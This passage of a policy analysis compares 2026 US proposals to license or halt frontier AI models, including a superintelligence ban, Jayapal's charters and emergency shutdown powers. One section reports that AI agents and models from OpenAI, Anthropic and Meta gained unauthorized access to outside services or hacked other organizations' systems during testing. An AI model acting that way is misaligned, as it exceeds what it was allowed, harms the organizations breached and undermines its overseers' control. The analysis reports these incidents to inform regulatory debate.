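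The company's own position is more worrying, because the summary says that entities that violate the prohibitions "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty", with no exception for honest mistakes. If the government could dissolve a developer because its approved model turned out to have a banned capability, the developer would have a strong reason not to look for one, or to hide any it found. A rule protecting any developer that promptly reported a danger and closed its service would remove most of that incentive.

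The bill would also apply to models already on sale when it became law, unlike Sam Altman's 2023 proposal and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which exempted existing models. A ban on a capability or an order to disable a system can apply to a model whether or not it has a permit.

The developer would need permission to distribute the model before publishing its weights, and the department could refuse. Once the weights were published, the department could not control every copy. Tom's Guide says the ban on superintelligence extends to acquiring such a system. If the same rule applied to models with precursor characteristics, people who had lawfully downloaded this model in June might be committing a crime by keeping it in October.

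### The argument over a pause

Sanders based his main argument on the companies' own statements. He told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control it is irresponsible" to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar objected to voluntary commitments that depend on each company's tolerance for risk and said no other industry works that way.

Sanders's office also cited recent accidents. OpenAI's agents had gained access to four public services besides Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations, and a Meta model had hacked another company after an error in a test's setup gave it internet access.

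These accidents are the best evidence for requiring permission to develop a model as well as to release one. They all happened during testing, so a license that covered only public release would not have prevented them. MIRI had made much the same argument to four senators in 2024. An authorization to develop a model could require developers to test it on properly isolated computers. But the accidents are a stronger reason to regulate testing than to stop all development of advanced models until a new department exists.

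When the sponsors announced the bill, Sanders's office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises to pause if their technology became unsafe. That was too sweeping, since OpenAI had said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. But the companies still decided when to pause and when to resume, which was Casar's complaint.

Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that it was wrong to gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their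 support shows that some people who build these systems fear them, but it is weaker evidence about whether this bill would work.

Even some groups that worry about superintelligence did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but thought "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

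The most common objection was that the United States should not stop alone. This objection is stronger against a pause than against a license, because developers can keep training their next models during a license review but not during a pause. An American developer six months ahead of a Chinese rival would lose its lead after six months of a pause and be six months behind after a year.

This calculation assumes that the rival keeps working at the same speed and doesn't depend on American research or chips. The effect of a pause also depends on the size of the lead. The week the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he was right, a short pause would give up relatively little of that lead, though he meant the remark as a reason to keep going.

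Sanders and Casar responded by proposing to make an international ban on superintelligence American policy, supported by export controls and cooperation with allies. Their proposed department would work with the State Department on agreements. This would help only if China agreed, and the domestic pause would begin whether or not it did. A bill that required licenses immediately but delayed a pause until other leading countries accepted one would have been easier to defend against this objection.

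### Jayapal's charters

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would regulate companies in much more detail. She released it as a framework on October 1 and had not introduced it as a bill by late November. Every AI company would need a charter to operate. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while Congress would have to approve larger ones. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the authority.

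Besides obtaining a charter, companies would have to show that high-risk systems were safe in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before releasing them, Broadband Breakfast reports. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their companies were complying. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board, and would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm.

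Many of the other conditions have little to do with dangerous models. Companies would have to recognize unions and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. They could not use copyrighted work without permission and payment. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. A chartered company also could not operate in search or social media.

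These rules would break up some of the largest developers. Amazon, which is based in Jayapal's district, sells cloud computing and also develops its own Nova models, so it would probably have to give up one or the other. Google could hardly keep both its search engine and its AI models. Jayapal argues that separation would stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the AI developers that depend on them. That is a reasonable aim for competition law, but including it in a safety license means that a company with a safe model could lose the right to operate for reasons unrelated to safety.

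The framework does not define "AI company", so the term might cover only businesses that train large models, or it could include a hospital that builds software to read X-rays. The $1 billion threshold would also be a problem, because a private company's value can change abruptly when investors buy new shares. A startup that went from $900 million to $1.1 billion would then need an act of Congress, and the law would need a rule on whether it could keep operating while it waited.

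Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework. She pointed out that companies in banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power must accept conditions set for the public's benefit before they can operate, "and AI companies should be no different". The comparison supports licensing by an expert agency more than approval by Congress, which does not vote on each new bank, drug or reactor.

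### Ten-year charters and a vote in Congress

An office in the Treasury Department now charters national banks, but Congress itself chartered the Second Bank of the United States for 20 years from 1816. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal in 1832 after a political fight over the bank's power, and the charter expired in 1836. If Congress granted and renewed AI charters by passing laws, a large AI company could face a similar fight every ten years, and the president could veto its charter out of dislike for its owner. Critics of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft feared this kind of favoritism from a panel of officials, and politicians would have even less obligation to give reasons.

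The Administrative Procedure Act would also treat large and small companies differently. It keeps a license in force while an agency considers its renewal, but Congress is not an agency under the Act. A large company's charter, which would come directly from Congress, would therefore expire if Congress failed to vote in time, while a small company's would continue. Jayapal could avoid this with a clause extending every charter until there was a decision.

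Broadband Breakfast reports no terms for revoking a charter before its ten years are up. A bill would need to specify whether the new authority could revoke a charter that Congress had granted. Under *Seatrain*, the authority could not safely assume it had that power. If only Congress could revoke a charter, doing so would take another law, which would be too slow in an emergency. The company might also argue that a law aimed at it alone was a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, which the Constitution forbids.

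Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. In the test case, an inspector could therefore stop the model in October even though the developer had a good record and the government had not revoked its charter. Much would still depend on details the bill would have to supply, including how serious a danger must be, how long a shutdown could last and who would hear the developer's appeal.

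Jayapal's plan might also help the government find the danger, because certified nonprofits as well as officials could test systems in use. In most of the other proposals, outside testers get access only from the developer or a required auditor. Once the developer's executives knew about the danger, they could not honestly sign the next quarterly certificate without addressing it.

Read strictly, the shutdown rule would ban developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered, because they must keep a working shutdown mechanism and cannot shut down copies that other people run. A bill should either state this ban openly or limit the rule to services the company runs itself.

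### The White House accord and the AI Safety Board bill

On September 29, between the two licensing proposals, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

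In the test case, the auditor might warn the developer's board, and the board might close the service. If the board refused, the accord would give the government no power to overrule it. The accord resembles the commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023, which Senator Richard Blumenthal called unenforceable, but it adds an outside auditor, who can make it harder for a company to ignore a problem without anyone noticing.

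A more demanding Senate proposal from the same month would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models before their release, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in late September. A right of access lets officials look for dangers, but it works as a license only if the developer must also wait for their approval. A fixed period of access before release would not help with a danger that testers discovered four months after release.

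### The November election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Pollsters did not ask them to choose between licenses, audits and emergency orders, so the result is evidence that voters want Congress to act, but weaker evidence of which measures they want.

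The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee. Like the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a licensing law. A Senate minority can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. That is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than Democrats have. These counts assume that every Democrat supports licensing, which is unlikely.

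A narrower rule might pass as part of a larger bill that a president is reluctant to veto. In November lawmakers were trying to attach restrictions on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill, with support from House leaders of both parties. Chip controls had much broader support than licensing, but the same method could work for a power to stop dangerous models.

The two lawmakers set to lead the new Congress had not clearly taken a side on licensing. Representative Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders opposed because it would take work from their committees. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Schumer had not given his view of the joint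 committee, and the AI roadmap he helped write in 2024 did not recommend licenses.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee the last time Democrats controlled the Senate, came closer to licensing with her October plan for mandatory audits before release. The clearest supporters of licensing were Sanders, Casar and Jayapal. Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus and Jayapal used to, so both speak for an important part of the new majority. Support was narrower than in 2023, though, when Republican senators Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley also backed licenses.

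### The House plans of November

One of two House efforts that drew attention after the election was a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for developers that use AI to build its own successors largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

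The change to incident reporting could fix a weakness in the July bill, which did not require developers below the highest tier to report a dangerous capability that nobody had yet used. If Trahan's expanded duty covered such discoveries, the Secretary of Commerce would be much more likely to learn of the danger in the test case in time to issue an emergency order.

Going ahead without Obernolte would probably not matter much in the House, where Democrats will have a comfortable majority, but it could hurt a bill's chances in the Senate. The July bill's main political advantage was having a sponsor from each party. A bill that only Democrats support would be easier for Senate Republicans to block and for Trump to veto.

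Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline for a separate bill. Beyer also became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, along with George Whitesides of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. The caucus has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI bills. If an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they would also use contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress.

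Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, in a roadmap that included mandatory incident reports and liability rules. A government could have that authority without approving every model before deployment.

The July version would have barred most state licensing of frontier models, but Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules. If that change applied to approval requirements, a state could require licenses even if Congress did not. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.
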